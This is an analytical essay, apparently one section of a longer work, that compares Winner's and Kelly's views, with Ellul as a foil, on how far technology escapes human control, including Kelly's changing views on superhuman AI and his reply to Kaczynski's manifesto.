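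At a 1979 conference that Winner attended, transcribed in Daedalus' *Modern Technology* (1980), the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum pointed out that the street map of Manhattan is complex but easy to understand because it has a principle of organization. Other complexity, he said, is incoherence, which in a society he attributed to a lack of tradition or lasting values. He thought people were most tempted by technological fixes when faced with such incoherence. If he was right, better design could make some systems intelligible, but it would not help where people disagree about what a system is for.

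Winner's most dramatic example of lost control is from 1 August 1914. Kaiser Wilhelm II had already ordered the German army to mobilize when he heard that Britain might keep France out of the war. He told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to stop the advance in the west, but Moltke said it was impossible. The plan moved two million men by a fixed timetable, and just one of the forty army corps needed 6,010 railway cars, in 140 trains, with as many again for its supplies. Yet the historian Barbara Tuchman, Winner's source, points to evidence that the army could have halted the plan. Winner says this was no comfort to the Kaiser, who knew only how to start it. But if Tuchman is right, the Kaiser lost control to a general who told him something untrue, which is closer to Melman's view.

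Complexity also makes it hard to hold anyone responsible. After American soldiers massacred civilians at My Lai in Vietnam, Lieutenant William Calley's lawyers argued that he was a mere cipher in a vast military machine, while his superiors said they had not known what was happening. Winner wrote, "Both proximity and distance count as excuses." He expected similar trouble with computers. Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, had argued that someone who writes an evolving program may not understand its limits, and so deserves neither full credit nor full blame for what it does. Winner asked what would stop such a program from doing serious harm.

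A presidential panel that studied the Pentagon in the late 1960s often could not find out who had made important decisions. This weakens Melman's advice to identify the people at the top, but it does not show that nobody was in charge, because an organization too complicated for outsiders to follow can be very convenient for the people running it. Winner himself describes "plausible deniability", in which officials arrange not to receive certain information so they can truthfully say later that they did not know.

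### Frankenstein's neglect

Ong complained that Ellul made technology into a Frankenstein's monster, but Winner thinks most people picture the monster from the films rather than the one in Mary Shelley's novel. In the films, a crazed assistant steals a criminal's brain and the creature goes on a rampage. In the novel there is no stolen brain, and the creature starts out harmless. Victor Frankenstein brings it to life, panics and runs away. Left to itself, the creature learns to speak by eavesdropping on a family and teaches itself to read. More than two years later it finds Victor in the Alps and asks him to do his duty as its maker. Victor agrees to build it a companion, but he changes his mind and tears the unfinished female to pieces. The creature takes revenge by killing Victor's bride.

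Winner reads Frankenstein as the story of a man who makes something powerful but refuses to look after it. He thinks modern societies have done the same, and calls technology "an unfinished creation, largely forgotten and uncared for". The neglect is understandable, because people want devices partly so that they can stop thinking about how to get things done. But Victor made his creature alone, while the systems in Winner's chapter on complexity have thousands of makers, none of whom can answer for the whole. It is therefore hard to say who abandoned such a system or who should now take responsibility for it.

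Winner proposes making it a public responsibility to look after technology. He thinks that technology already *is* legislation, because roads, factories and power networks shape people's lives as laws do. Most reformers, he says, think instead that technology *requires* legislation, meaning rules that reduce its risks and share its burdens fairly. He compares the public to delegates who sleep through the convention that writes their constitution, and describes their condition as sleepwalking rather than determinism.

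Winner suggests some rules for designing and choosing technologies. The people who will live with a technology should take part in designing it. Nonexperts should be able to understand it, and it should be easy to change. If two technologies do the same job, the better one leaves people less dependent on it. He admits that these proposals sound utopian, and that existing systems already take up the available space and resources.

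### From technology in general to particular designs

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), Winner turned from the technological order as a whole to individual bridges and machines. He argued that an artifact's design can settle a political question before anyone uses it. He defined politics as arrangements of power and authority among people, and what people do within those arrangements.

Winner's most famous example is the low bridges over Long Island's parkways. Robert Moses, who built roads and parks in New York from the 1920s to the 1970s, put up about two hundred of them. Some had only nine feet of clearance at the kerb, and buses were twelve feet tall. Winner, relying on Robert Caro's biography, says Moses chose the height to discourage buses, and with them the poor and black New Yorkers who normally used public transport. This limited their access to Jones Beach, Moses's public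 park. Moses also vetoed a plan to extend the railway there.

The sociologist Bernward Joerges disputed the story in 1999, arguing that the authorities already barred buses from the parkways and that people could get to the beach by other roads. Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper treated the story as an urban legend the same year. If Joerges was right, the bridges at most reinforced the existing ban. Moses may still have wanted what Caro says he wanted, and a bridge is harder to change than a rule. But the case is no longer a clear example of a design that excluded people by itself.

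The essay has better examples. In the mid-1880s, Cyrus McCormick II spent an estimated $500,000 on pneumatic moulding machines for his reaper factory in Chicago. They made worse castings than the old process and cost more to run, but unskilled workers could operate them, so McCormick could get rid of the skilled moulders who had organized a union. According to the historian Robert Ozanne, on whom Winner relies, that was the purpose. McCormick gave up the machines after three years, and by then the union was gone. This counts against Ellul's claim that people automatically choose the most efficient method, since McCormick knowingly paid for a worse one because it gave him power over his workers.

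A design can also redistribute power without anyone intending it. Researchers at the University of California developed a machine that harvests tomatoes in a single pass, and bred tougher, less tasty tomatoes to survive it. The machine saved five to seven dollars a ton compared with picking by hand, but it cost more than $50,000, so it was economical only for large growers. California had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 in 1973, although the harvest grew. By the late 1970s, about 32,000 jobs had disappeared. Farmworkers and others sued the university for spending tax money on research that helped a few private interests. The university answered that accepting their argument would end all research with a practical use. Winner blames a long-standing habit in agricultural research of working on the problems of big growers, rather than a plot against small farms.

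Winner separates the decision whether to adopt a technology from later decisions about its features. These decisions correspond to two of the four powers of steering, the power over whether people build a technology and the power over its form. He adds that people have by far the most freedom when they first introduce a technology, because money, equipment and habits soon fix the early choices in place.

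Winner thought that for some technologies, only the first decision, whether to adopt them, counts. Whoever owns an atomic bomb has to keep it under a strict chain of command, in a democracy as much as in a dictatorship. He thought nuclear power had a similar tendency. If power companies began to recycle plutonium as fuel, the danger of theft would give governments a strong reason to run background checks, tap telephones and watch people in secret. He was more careful about solar energy. When its supporters told him that it suited a democratic society, he replied that the result would depend on what equipment people built and who owned and ran it.

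People easily confuse what a technology requires with what merely suits it. The historian Alfred Chandler showed that American railways developed large hierarchies of managers, which small family firms could not have replaced. This shows that hierarchy worked, but not that it was necessary. Winner leaves open whether workers could have run such systems themselves, and says the answer depends partly on how people weigh efficiency against a worker's right to take part in decisions.

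### Where Winner parts from Ellul

Ellul expected the state to bring all large systems under one central plan, because no other body could coordinate them, and he expected a small elite of technicians to run it. Winner disagreed on both points. He thought large organizations such as utilities and arms manufacturers would be strong enough to resist a central authority, and would more often get what they needed from the state than take orders from it. He also did not think the experts had to be in charge, since a senator, for example, needs no technical training to know how many jobs depend on the local aircraft factory.

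Winner therefore treats the loss of control as a political condition that politics could change. Other people could have opposed McCormick's reasons for buying his machines. California could have paid for research that suited small farms. Ellul, however, addressed his advice mainly to individuals, and Winner counts Ellul's call for defiant, free individuals among the remedies he finds trivial next to the size of the problem.

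But in Winner's own account, large organizations have already bent politics to their purposes. If utilities dominate their regulators and manufacturers shape what the public wants, people who want change have to seek it through compromised institutions. Reform is still possible in places. In the 1970s disabled Americans organized to show how buses, buildings and pavements shut them out of public life, and Winner reports that designers were starting to rebuild these. The reform was easier because no bus company had to stop running buses. Winner's theory predicts much more resistance when a reform threatens an organization's growth or reason for existing.

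### Disconnecting systems to learn from them

Winner's own remedy is epistemological Luddism, which means deliberately disconnecting a system to find out what it does to the people who depend on it. The original Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machinery in the early nineteenth century. Winner defends them for asking two good questions about a new machine, whether it improved the product and whether it improved the work. He does not want anyone to smash machines or endanger lives.

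Winner describes three ways people could stop using or maintaining technology they depend on. A group could agree to give up cars, televisions or telephones for a time, observe what they miss, and then decide whether to take them back and on what terms. Reformers in a school, factory or public agency could disconnect part of its machinery and study the confusion that followed. Winner thinks the most important method is to stop repairing systems that are failing. His examples are the ever larger motorways, sewers and water supplies that keep sprawling cities going. He would rather let some of these systems stop working and look for other ways to live.

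The method works best with small groups and household devices. A family that switches off its television for a month will learn something about its own habits. If it gives up its car in a suburb built for drivers, it will mostly learn how hard it is to live there without one. The whole town would have to take part to find out what life with fewer cars could be like, and somebody would have to run buses and open shops within walking distance. That would take years and a good deal of public money, so it would be a transport policy rather than an experiment.

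Winner's rule about safety makes it hard to shut down the largest networks. Cutting off a city's water or electricity would endanger somebody, yet these are the systems people depend on most. Letting them decay would be slower but not obviously kinder, because only the rich could move away or buy generators. Winner also asks people to agree in advance when they give up a device together, but the thousands who share a water supply will not all agree. As with Ellul's non-power, competing firms would also face the problem that their rivals may not join in.

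Winner calls his proposal a method of inquiry, not a solution, and he expects it to cause some chaos. It is much more practical early on, when, as he argues in a later essay, people have the most freedom to choose. For example, the Skolts could have kept one herd in the old way for a few winters while their neighbours tried snowmobiles, and then compared the results. Once the reindeer had gone wild, the Skolts would have had to tame them again before starting the comparison.

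## Kelly's case: technology has its own direction and following it widens choice

Winner wanted people to switch systems off to learn how they were affected by them, but Kelly thinks people learn more by trying new ones and watching closely. He agrees that makers no longer fully control technology as a whole, but he compares this to a child growing up and thinks technology does slightly more good than harm on balance.

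### From networks to the technium

In *Out of Control* (1994), Kelly collected examples of machines that behaved somewhat like living things, including programs that copied themselves, primitive robots that assembled themselves, and electrical grids that repaired their own faults. He was struck by how well such systems, including e-mail networks and software bred by mutation and selection, worked with nobody in command. But engineers had still set the rules for routing messages, and the researchers who bred the software had decided which programs were good enough to keep, so they still controlled the goal even though they had given up control of the details.

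*What Technology Wants* (2010) extends the idea from particular systems to everything people have made. Bookforum's reviewer called the earlier book theoretical and this one theological.

Kelly considered calling the whole system "culture", but he chose "technium" because he wanted a word that also covered the way inventions lead to more inventions. People need a saw to cut a hammer's handle, for example, and a hammer to pound a saw's blade. *Hamlet* and the code behind a web page both belong to the technium because they are useful things that a mind has produced. Kelly explains that the technium also includes the patent system, as well as the technologies people patent.

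In a talk on the day the book came out, Kelly held up his mobile phone and said it was about the size and shape of a caveman's stone tool. One person could make the tool, but everyone in the room together could not have made the phone, which depended on about a thousand other technologies.

The historian David Nye, reviewing the book in American Scientist (2011), thought the concept of the technium was so broad that it "can define nothing". This breadth is a particular problem for the claim that the technium is partly independent of people. If the technium includes their ideas, laws and institutions, then people's decisions drive much of its development. Kelly more or less accepts this, writing that the technium's autonomy includes "us and our collective minds".

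### Signs of independence

Kelly admits that nothing in the technium shows all five of his marks of autonomy, which range from self-repair to self-improvement. Computer viruses, for example, copy themselves, but copying is not one of the five marks, and the viruses do not improve themselves.

Kelly also looks for autonomy in the global computer network, which he estimated had about as many transistors as a brain has neurons. Engineers can trace most transmission errors to hackers, faulty machines or damaged lines, but he says that in a few per cent of cases the data "somehow changed themselves". This is weak evidence, because an error can have an ordinary cause that nobody has found. He adds that network traffic has come to resemble the patterns of self-organizing systems, but concedes that this does not prove autonomy.

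Kelly compares technology's unconscious "wants" to the way a plant leans towards the light. He lists 13 things that technology wants more of: efficiency, opportunity, emergence, complexity, diversity, specialization, ubiquity, freedom, mutualism, beauty, sentience, structure and evolvability. He believes the same tendencies run through the history of the universe, wherever order increases. For instance, early life consisted of one general kind of cell, while a human body has about 250 kinds. Similarly, people began with a general-purpose hammer, then made special ones for each trade.

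Kelly wants people to use the list to judge new technologies. He finds that industrial farming, for example, increases efficiency, complexity and specialization but not diversity or beauty. As a "rough first pass", he concludes that mechanized farming was inevitable, and that more varied, local farms will eventually grow up alongside it. But he doesn't say how to weigh the items, so someone who cared most about diversity could use the same list to reach a different conclusion. American Scientist's reviewer called the list arbitrary and doubted that its items were compatible. More structure and specialization, for example, may not bring more freedom.

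### Three forces

Kelly thinks three forces shape technology, and he matches them to three that he thinks shape living things.

| Force | In living things | In technology |
|---|---|---|
| Structural necessity | Physics and self-organization favour certain forms, such as eyes and wings. | They favour electric motors and binary computing. |
| Historical accident | Chance events send a species down one path instead of another. | Earlier inventions limit later ones. |
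| Adaptation or intention | Natural selection keeps what survives. | People choose what to make and how to use it. |

Kelly's example of historical accident is air-conditioning. Because the United States already had motorways, air-conditioning encouraged people to build suburbs across the hot South. In a country without cars, it would have had different effects.

The third force is the only one that differs between the two columns, because people design machines and nobody designs species. Kelly compares the result to a person's character, which depends on genes, upbringing and the person's own decisions. Everyone goes through adolescence, he says, but not everyone has to become a delinquent. Similarly, a society that industrializes will get assembly lines and mass education, but it can decide whether its factories aim for the highest output or for skilled workers, and whether its schools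 favour equality, excellence or innovation.

Kelly uses a satellite photograph of East Asia at night to show how much such decisions matter. In it, North Korea is a dark patch among brightly lit neighbours. He cites the economist Paul Romer, who attributes the darkness to policy, since the technology for lighting the country exists. Kelly calls the photograph a map of "technological choice". But the government made that choice, and most North Koreans had no say in it. Kelly writes about what "we" can choose but seldom says who decides.

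### Two senses of "inevitable"

In the weak sense, a technology is inevitable if somebody is bound to build it at least once. Sooner or later some tinkerer will prototype almost anything that can work, including jetpacks and glow-in-the-dark cats. Kelly considers this sense trivial. In the strong sense, the technology must also be adopted so widely that it dominates its field, and have too much momentum for passing fashions to divert it.

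Kelly tests both senses on the picture phone. An artist sketched one in 1878, two years after the telephone was patented, and the German post office demonstrated working prototypes in 1938. As a boy, Kelly saw AT&T's version at the 1964 World's Fair in New York. The company then installed picture phones in public booths in the city, but never had more than about 500 subscribers and gave up after ten years. About 45 years after the fair, Kelly and his wife were talking to their daughter in Shanghai over a free video link. Even then, he noted, few people made such calls regularly, and his own family didn't either.

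The picture phone was clearly inevitable in the weak sense. On the strong sense, Kelly says the story is evidence for both sides, but he also suggests that the repeated failures may show how strongly the invention was pushing to exist. Video calls have since become ordinary, which helps his case. But his theory sets no date, so AT&T's failure would have fit it just as well if video calls had stayed rare for another fifty years. He says his 13 trends are inevitable only in the long term, like water behind a dam, which will one day escape but may stay there for centuries.

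Kelly also borrows an analogy from the writer Robert Wright. A poppy seed is destined to become a poppy, even though many end up on bagels. Here "inevitable" describes what a thing is built to do rather than what will happen to it. A biologist can find the instructions for making a poppy in the seed's DNA, but Kelly infers technology's instructions from its long-term trends, so he can't use those instructions to explain the trends.

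Kelly thinks people can choose the particular version of a technology. "Telephones were inevitable, but the iPhone wasn't," he writes. He also thinks electric light bulbs had to come, but not the coil of tungsten in an oval glass bulb. He expects genetically engineered crops to be grown everywhere, but he thinks people can still decide whether the work is public or private, who regulates it, and whether breeders plan for the next generation or the next business quarter. Of the four powers of steering, Kelly therefore gives people real power over form and purpose, some over timing, and hardly any over whether a technology exists.

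This division depends heavily on how one describes an invention. The iPhone is a detail if the inevitable thing is "a telephone", but it looks much closer to inevitable if that thing is "a pocket computer that connects to everything". Kelly offers no rule for choosing the description in advance. The biologist Jerry Coyne made a similar complaint in The New York Times. He wrote that everything seems inevitable in hindsight, and that nobody could ever disprove Kelly's theory because Kelly claims only that the "conceptual essence" of an invention was inevitable.

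### The quarrel over evolution

Kelly's main evidence for inevitability in technology is that several people have often made the same invention at about the same time. He also draws on biology, arguing that if evolution has a direction of its own, it is easier to believe that technology continues in that direction. He points out that the venomous sting evolved separately at least twelve times, in animals as different as snakes, jellyfish and the platypus.

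He also describes an experiment in which Richard Lenski, at Michigan State University, put identical clones of *E. coli* into separate containers under the same conditions and let them breed for 40,000 generations. The lines developed similar traits, and their genes changed in roughly the same places, although the exact changes often differed. Kelly takes this as a sign that the history of life would come out much the same if it ran again. He notes that the bacteria had a constant environment. The history of life included at least one large meteorite, so the experiment supports him less than he suggests.

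Coyne cited that meteorite in his objection. It wiped out the dinosaurs and gave mammals their opportunity, and without it there might have been no people to invent anything. He accepted that living things have become more complex on average, but argued that evolution needed no inner drive to produce this trend, because the first organism was simple and any change had to be towards complexity. Much of life is still microbial, and fleas and tapeworms became simpler as they evolved. Coyne also listed traits that evolved only once, such as feathers and the human brain, and asked why intelligence like ours had not appeared more often if it was so useful.

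Another objection is that people repeatedly arriving at the same design doesn't prove it is the best one. Collins, in *Kelly's What Technology Wants*, compares possible designs to a landscape where higher ground means a better design. If there is only one peak, everyone who climbs will reach it, but if there are many, climbers who start in the same valley may all reach the same modest hill and never see the mountain beyond it.

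One of Kelly's own examples fits this picture well. Chlorophyll, the green molecule that plants use to capture sunlight, works best with red and blue light, although sunlight is strongest in yellow. The biochemist George Wald reasoned that if a better molecule were possible, evolution would have found it in billions of years, and Kelly agrees. But plants may have evolved a good enough molecule early on and had no easy route to a better one.

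Kelly admits in *What Technology Wants* that his view is "far from orthodoxy in biology today" and relies on what he calls a group of renegade biologists. In *My NYT review of What Technology Wants* (2010), a post on his blog Why Evolution Is True, Coyne describes an exchange at the New York Public Library shortly before the book came out. The moderator told Kelly that most orthodox biologists saw no inherent direction in evolution, and Kelly replied, "Well, they're wrong!"

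Coyne has the stronger argument about complexity, but he overstates his case elsewhere. He says Kelly sees evolution as driven by external forces towards goals, whereas Kelly attributes its direction to physics and to the internal organization of living things. Coyne also concedes that biologists still disagree about how repeatable evolution is, and that some of them use arguments much like Kelly's. In any case, a rough order of inventions doesn't depend on biology. Coyne himself points out that light bulbs had to come after electricity and that inventors everywhere have similar brains. These simpler explanations would account for much of what Kelly wants to explain, though they give no reason to think the direction is good.

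### Why more options should mean more good

Kelly thinks the direction is good because technology gives people more choices. He acknowledges that nearly half of technology may be harmful, and that cars kill 1.2 million people a year. But he thinks even a small excess of good over harm adds up over time.

Kelly imagines an invention that makes 100 people immortal but kills one person early. Even if people judged the lives gained and the life lost to be equal in value, he argues, the invention would still have done a little good, because it created a choice between immortality and death that nobody had before. He then multiplies this small advantage by the millions of inventions made each year.

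The multiplication works only if the inventions' other effects roughly cancel out. Suppose each invention adds 1 unit of good by being available. A million inventions will then produce a million units of good if their other effects average zero, but a net loss of a million units if those effects average 2 units of harm. Multiplying by a large number makes the total bigger but doesn't determine whether it is positive. A single disastrous invention could also outweigh many useful ones.

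It also matters who gets the choice. The person who dies early in Kelly's example may have had no say. When the Skolt Sami adopted snowmobiles, families who could afford the machines gained an option, but many others could no longer live by herding. Kelly allows that some possibilities restrict future choices, but he doesn't subtract those lost choices in his example.

His real cases are more persuasive. Nathan Rothschild, the richest man in the world in the early nineteenth century, died of an infected abscess that a three-dollar tube of antibiotic would cure today. In his launch-day talk, Kelly asked what the world would have lost if Mozart had been born before the piano. He thought children alive now must have talents that need tools nobody has made yet, and concluded that people have a duty to increase the amount of technology in the world. He included clean water, food and education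 in that technology. Many children lack these, but the means to provide them already exist, so the shortage is due more to money and politics than to a lack of invention.

Kelly also points to the million people who move from the countryside to cities every week, often into slums. They could take a bus back to their villages, he says, but few do. He cites research that found that people in richer countries are more satisfied on average. He suggests, as his own interpretation, that they value the extra choices more than the extra possessions, but the research as he describes it doesn't separate the two.

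Kelly is surprisingly selective about the technology he uses at home. When he wrote the book, he had no smartphone or laptop, and his children had grown up without television. He wanted to have as many options as possible but use only a few of them. His argument is most convincing for technologies that people can choose not to use, and less so for cars, which can become a necessity even for people who would rather walk.

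### Learning by use

New technologies bring harms as well as choices, so Kelly needs a way to deal with the harms. He mainly criticizes the precautionary principle, which he traces to the Rio Declaration of 1992. He says every version requires people to show that a technology is harmless before they adopt it. A strict version he quotes does require this. The Rio wording, which he also quotes, only rules out using scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental damage, so one could accept it and still allow most new inventions.

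Kelly argues more convincingly that the most important effects of a technology appear only after many people use it. Early critics of the car worried that its engine would explode or its brakes would fail. They could not have learned much about smog, traffic jams and long commutes by testing one car. Inventors are also poor at predicting how people will use their inventions. Thomas Edison listed possible uses for his phonograph, including talking clocks and recordings of people's dying words, and added music almost as an afterthought.

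The alternative is the proactionary principle, which the transhumanist philosopher Max More set out in 2004 in ten guidelines. Kelly reduced them to five "proactions":

1. **Anticipation.** People imagine as many good and bad outcomes as they can, and ask what would happen if everyone had the technology for free. Kelly expects precise predictions to be wrong and treats the exercise as a rehearsal.
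2. **Continual assessment.** They go on testing a technology for as long as anyone uses it, and on different groups of users.
3. **Prioritization of risks, including natural ones.** They deal with proven dangers before hypothetical ones, and count the danger of doing nothing. Someone who objects to an insecticide, for example, has to consider deaths from malaria.
4. **Rapid correction of harm.** Makers expect faults, as programmers expect bugs, and fix them quickly. They also compensate people for actual damage, which Kelly admits the software industry does not do.
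5. **Redirection instead of prohibition.** If a technology does harm in one job, people find it a better one.

Kelly uses the insecticide DDT as his model for redirection. Farmers sprayed it on cotton fields by the ton, and it got into rivers and wildlife. Applied in small amounts to the walls of houses, it had helped cut malaria by 70 per cent in the 1950s. Kelly would have kept DDT for houses and stopped its use on cotton. This is sensible, but it means forbidding farmers to spray their cotton with it, so redirection can require prohibition.

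Kelly thinks people can make almost any technology more "convivial", a term he takes from the social critic Ivan Illich. A convivial technology encourages cooperation and spreads control among many people. It is efficient, easy to modify and understandable to nonexperts, and people can choose alternatives to it. Colour photography became more convivial when cameras could process pictures themselves and people no longer had to send film to Kodak.

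Kelly approves of the rules on leaded petrol, tobacco and seat belts, so American Scientist's reviewer was not quite fair to him in warning that anyone who believes in inevitable progress will see little point in regulation. A bigger difficulty is that his programme relies on people being able to correct a technology late. He says that the worst effects show up only when a technology is almost everywhere, and elsewhere in the book that early choices harden over time until they are nearly impossible to change. If both are true, people will often discover a problem just when it has become very hard to fix.

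### Technologies that copy themselves

Correcting a technology late is hardest when it can reproduce. Kelly says this is becoming possible in genetics, robotics, information technology and nanotechnology (building machines on the scale of atoms). An engineered gene can pass down the generations and spread to other species. Security experts told him that none of the thousands of self-copying computer worms and viruses had died out. Researchers in artificial intelligence hope to build a mind that can design a smarter one, and Kelly asks what control people will have over the moral judgement of its descendants if they succeed.

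In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy called on researchers to give up the most dangerous of these technologies, as countries had given up biological weapons. Others wanted moratoriums on nanotechnology or gene therapy. Kelly calls this "exactly the wrong thing to do". He counted about forty large-scale bans in a thousand years and found that most did not last, so he expects these technologies to arrive whatever governments decide. He thinks a ban would drive them underground, where their worst features would develop, and deprive people of the experience they need to manage them. He proposes a "try-atorium" instead, in which people build the technologies, switch them on and learn to guide them.

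Kelly compares guiding technology to raising a child. Parents cannot change a child's nature, but they can encourage its good tendencies, keep it in good company and give it work that suits it. He thinks dangerous technologies need more of this attention than others, just as a bully needs more help than a well-behaved child. He mentions early experiments in building moral rules into artificial minds. His proof that such training can work is that parents manage to pass on values to their children, who are also powerful and self-willed.

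The comparison with children leaves out much of what makes them manageable. Children grow up slowly, start out much weaker than their parents, and share a human nature that parents understand from the inside. A failed upbringing produces one badly behaved adult, while a self-copying technology that goes wrong could produce a million copies. Kelly admits that self-copying makes his method harder, because the effects come too fast and too far in the future to test for easily now. He concludes that people should start sooner. But if people cannot take back what they release, each trial could be permanent, and Joy could use the same admission to argue for waiting.

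Kelly's best argument against waiting is the self-driving car. He points out that even if robot cars killed half a million people a year, they would still be much safer than human drivers. This is a good reason not to demand perfection from a machine when people can count its accidents and its maker can recall it, but both may be impossible with a self-copying technology.

### From many minds to a myth

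In 2010, Kelly already doubted that artificial minds would resemble human ones. In his launch-day talk, he called a pocket calculator a mind that is better than ours at arithmetic but can do nothing else, and said that it frightens nobody. He expected engineers to build many kinds of mind, including kinds that evolution could not produce, and thought that people would need all of them to understand the universe.

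In 2010 Kelly asked who would control minds that could design smarter ones, but over the next few years he became less worried about losing control. In *Why I Don't Worry About a Super AI*, he argued that AI was not improving exponentially, that people would reprogram any system they were unhappy with, and that systems reprogramming themselves was the least likely of many scenarios. He thought that critics relied too much on fear and that AI was a great opportunity.

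His best-known statement on AI is an essay of April 2017, which first appeared in the online magazine Backchannel. Audiences kept asking him whether AI would take everyone's jobs and drive humanity extinct. In the copy on his own blog, The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, he acknowledges that Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates, among others, took the danger seriously, and that a panel of nine experts had recently agreed that superhuman intelligence was inevitable and not far off. Leonhard (2017), in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, reposted the five assumptions that Kelly attacked:

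- AI is already getting smarter than people at an exponential rate.
- Engineers will give it a general-purpose intelligence like our own.
- They can reproduce human intelligence in silicon.
- Intelligence can grow without limit.
- A superintelligence could solve most of our problems.

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017) thought that intelligence had many dimensions, which made the phrase "smarter than humans" meaningless. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, by contrast, had drawn intelligence as a single line with small animals near the bottom. Kelly also denied that humans have general-purpose minds and predicted that AIs would not have them either.

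Intelligence may well have many dimensions, but Kelly's conclusion doesn't follow. A calculator is better than a person at arithmetic and worse at everything else, so neither is simply smarter. But a machine that was better than people at everything would be smarter than they are, however the abilities were weighted. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, also found the essay unconvincing. It called it almost certain that machine intelligence would eventually surpass ours, quite possibly within our lifetimes. Kelly's prediction about general-purpose minds has held up poorly too, since the same AI system can now write software, prove theorems and hold a conversation.

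The essay also fits awkwardly with the rest of his work. In 2010 he had counted artificial minds among the technologies nobody could stop. Seven years later he called superhuman AI a myth, when many of the people building AI called it inevitable. He could say that AI in general is inevitable, as the telephone was, and that superhuman AI is only one particular form of it, as the iPhone was of the telephone, and so is not inevitable. But his theory gives no way to tell beforehand which technologies are inevitable, so it could not have settled his disagreement with the nine experts.

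Kelly has since changed his mind about how well people will understand their machines. In 2010 he described three possible futures. In the first, most technology would stay simple because simple things work, and in the second, its complexity would level off. In the third, which he considered only a remote possibility, the most complex things people used each day would be beyond any single person's comprehension. When Cooperman e-mailed to ask whether he was still betting on the first, Kelly replied, "These days I think we are moving towards #3" (*The Technium, and how Kevin Kelly Changed His Mind*, 2023). If he is right, fewer technologies will pass his test that nonexperts can understand how they work. Technologies will also be harder to bring up like children, because parents usually correct a child by working out what the child was trying to do.

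## Whether the three share a premise, and why their verdicts differ

At the end of *What Technology Wants*, Kelly listed the books that had helped him most, in order of importance, and put Winner's *Autonomous Technology* first. He wrote that Winner "comes closest to my own notions about technology's autonomy", although Winner had reached very different conclusions. The two men agreed on less than Kelly thought. They differed partly over what technology does, as well as over whether to welcome it, and much of their disagreement, like Ellul's with Kelly, is about what it means to be free.

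### What Kelly took from Winner

Kelly opens his chapter on guiding technology with the French poet Paul Valéry's question of whether the human mind can master what it has made. In his notes he credits page 13 of Winner's book, where the first chapter begins. But Ellul does not appear in Kelly's index. Kelly mentions the French word *technique* only to reject it, because he thinks it misses the way tools lead to more tools. This is odd, since Ellul had listed self-augmentation among the main characteristics of technique decades earlier.

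In a review, Joseph Reagle called Kelly's engagement with Winner "cursory". Kelly quotes Winner half a dozen times, mostly for support, but the quotations need some care because much of Winner's book describes what other people believed. For example, Kelly asks whether technology moves as "a self-propelling, self-sustaining, ineluctable flow", and credits the phrase to Winner. It would be wrong as a summary of Winner's own position, because he concluded that people were sleepwalking and so could wake up. Kelly also quotes him as writing that technology moves onward "as if by cause and effect". With "as if", Winner describes how the process looks without saying that it had to happen.

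Kelly's argument is stronger when he quotes a remark from Winner's account of drift, that people have come to count on technology doing more than they intend. But Winner saw this as a failure to look ahead, whereas Kelly takes it as a reason to try new things immediately.

### How much they agree on

All three writers think that nobody plans technology as a whole, that its results go beyond what its makers intended, and that earlier choices limit later ones. They disagree about almost everything more specific than that.

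| | Ellul | Winner | Kelly |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What drives the process** | People compete to use the most efficient method. | People come to depend on large systems, and organizations adjust public goals to suit them. | Technology organizes itself much as life does, within limits set by physics and past inventions. |
| **How complete the autonomy is** | Nearly complete, in every field of life. | Partial, and a political condition. | Slight, but growing. |
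| **Whether people can undo it** | Only through a general war, a mass refusal or an act of God. | In places, and most easily at the start. | They cannot change the overall direction, but they can change the form. |

The first row explains part of why the three disagree about whether to welcome technology. In Ellul's account, the process favours whatever works best, even if it makes people miserable. Kelly thinks the process continues the evolution of life, which he considers good, so he has a reason to trust it that Ellul and Winner lack. A reader who doubts that evolution has a good direction can't rely on that reason, but can still accept that nobody planned the result.

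The three also mean different things by technology. Ellul's technique covers only methods chosen for efficiency, while Kelly's technium also includes *Hamlet* and the law. When the farmer and essayist Wendell Berry asked how a steam engine could make anyone better, Kelly answered that law is a technology and that it makes people fairer and more responsible. Ellul feared that efficient methods would crowd out other values. If the poems and moral codes that express those values also count as technology, a growing technium can't crowd them out, because it already contains them. Kelly's definition therefore makes Ellul's complaint hard to state but doesn't answer it.

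### Kaczynski's argument and Kelly's answer

Kelly thought that one of the clearest statements of technology's autonomy came from a murderer. Ted Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor known as the Unabomber, set off 16 bombs, which killed three people and injured 23, to get newspapers to publish his manifesto against industrial society. Kelly called a chapter "The Unabomber Was Right", although some friends had advised him not to mention Kaczynski at all. He agreed that technology is a single system with its own agenda, and that it follows technical necessity rather than anyone's ideology. He condemned the murders and rejected most of the rest of the argument, which he reconstructed like this:

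1. Every society limits personal freedom to keep order, and technology makes society stronger, so it leaves individuals less free.
2. Technology also destroys nature, which strengthens it for now but will eventually make it collapse.
3. In the meantime it grows too fast for politics to restrain, and people who use technology to tame the system only strengthen it.
4. Since nobody can reform the system, people must destroy it by hastening its collapse.
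5. They must then make sure that it never recovers.

Ellul also thought that technical remedies only enlarge the system, but he recommended detachment and restraint, not destruction.

Kelly argues against the claim that technology makes individuals less free. He points out that Kaczynski lived for 25 years in a smoky shack in Montana without electricity or running water, where he could hoe his potatoes whenever he liked but do little else. Kelly says Kaczynski mistook this latitude for freedom. Kelly works at home, walks most afternoons in mountains where cougars live, and can hear a mathematician lecture one day and be in Death Valley the next. He thinks this range of possibilities makes him much freer than Kaczynski was.

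Kelly adds that Kaczynski himself was not independent of industrial society, since he rented a car to stock up at supermarkets. The collapse Kaczynski wanted would also kill billions of people, as he acknowledged in a prison interview. This is an overwhelming reason not to destroy industrial society, but it doesn't show that people in that society are free. People who would starve without a system depend on it completely, and that dependence was Kaczynski's complaint.

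Kelly's main evidence is the 2.5 billion people who moved to cities in the 60 years before he wrote. Many of them did well there. According to a United Nations report, two-thirds of households in Bangkok's older slums had a washing machine. Only 5 per cent of the first squatters in Rio de Janeiro's favelas could read, but 94 per cent of their children could. Kelly quotes an eighty-year-old Bedouin chief, whose people were leaving the desert for concrete flats, as saying the children would have more options.

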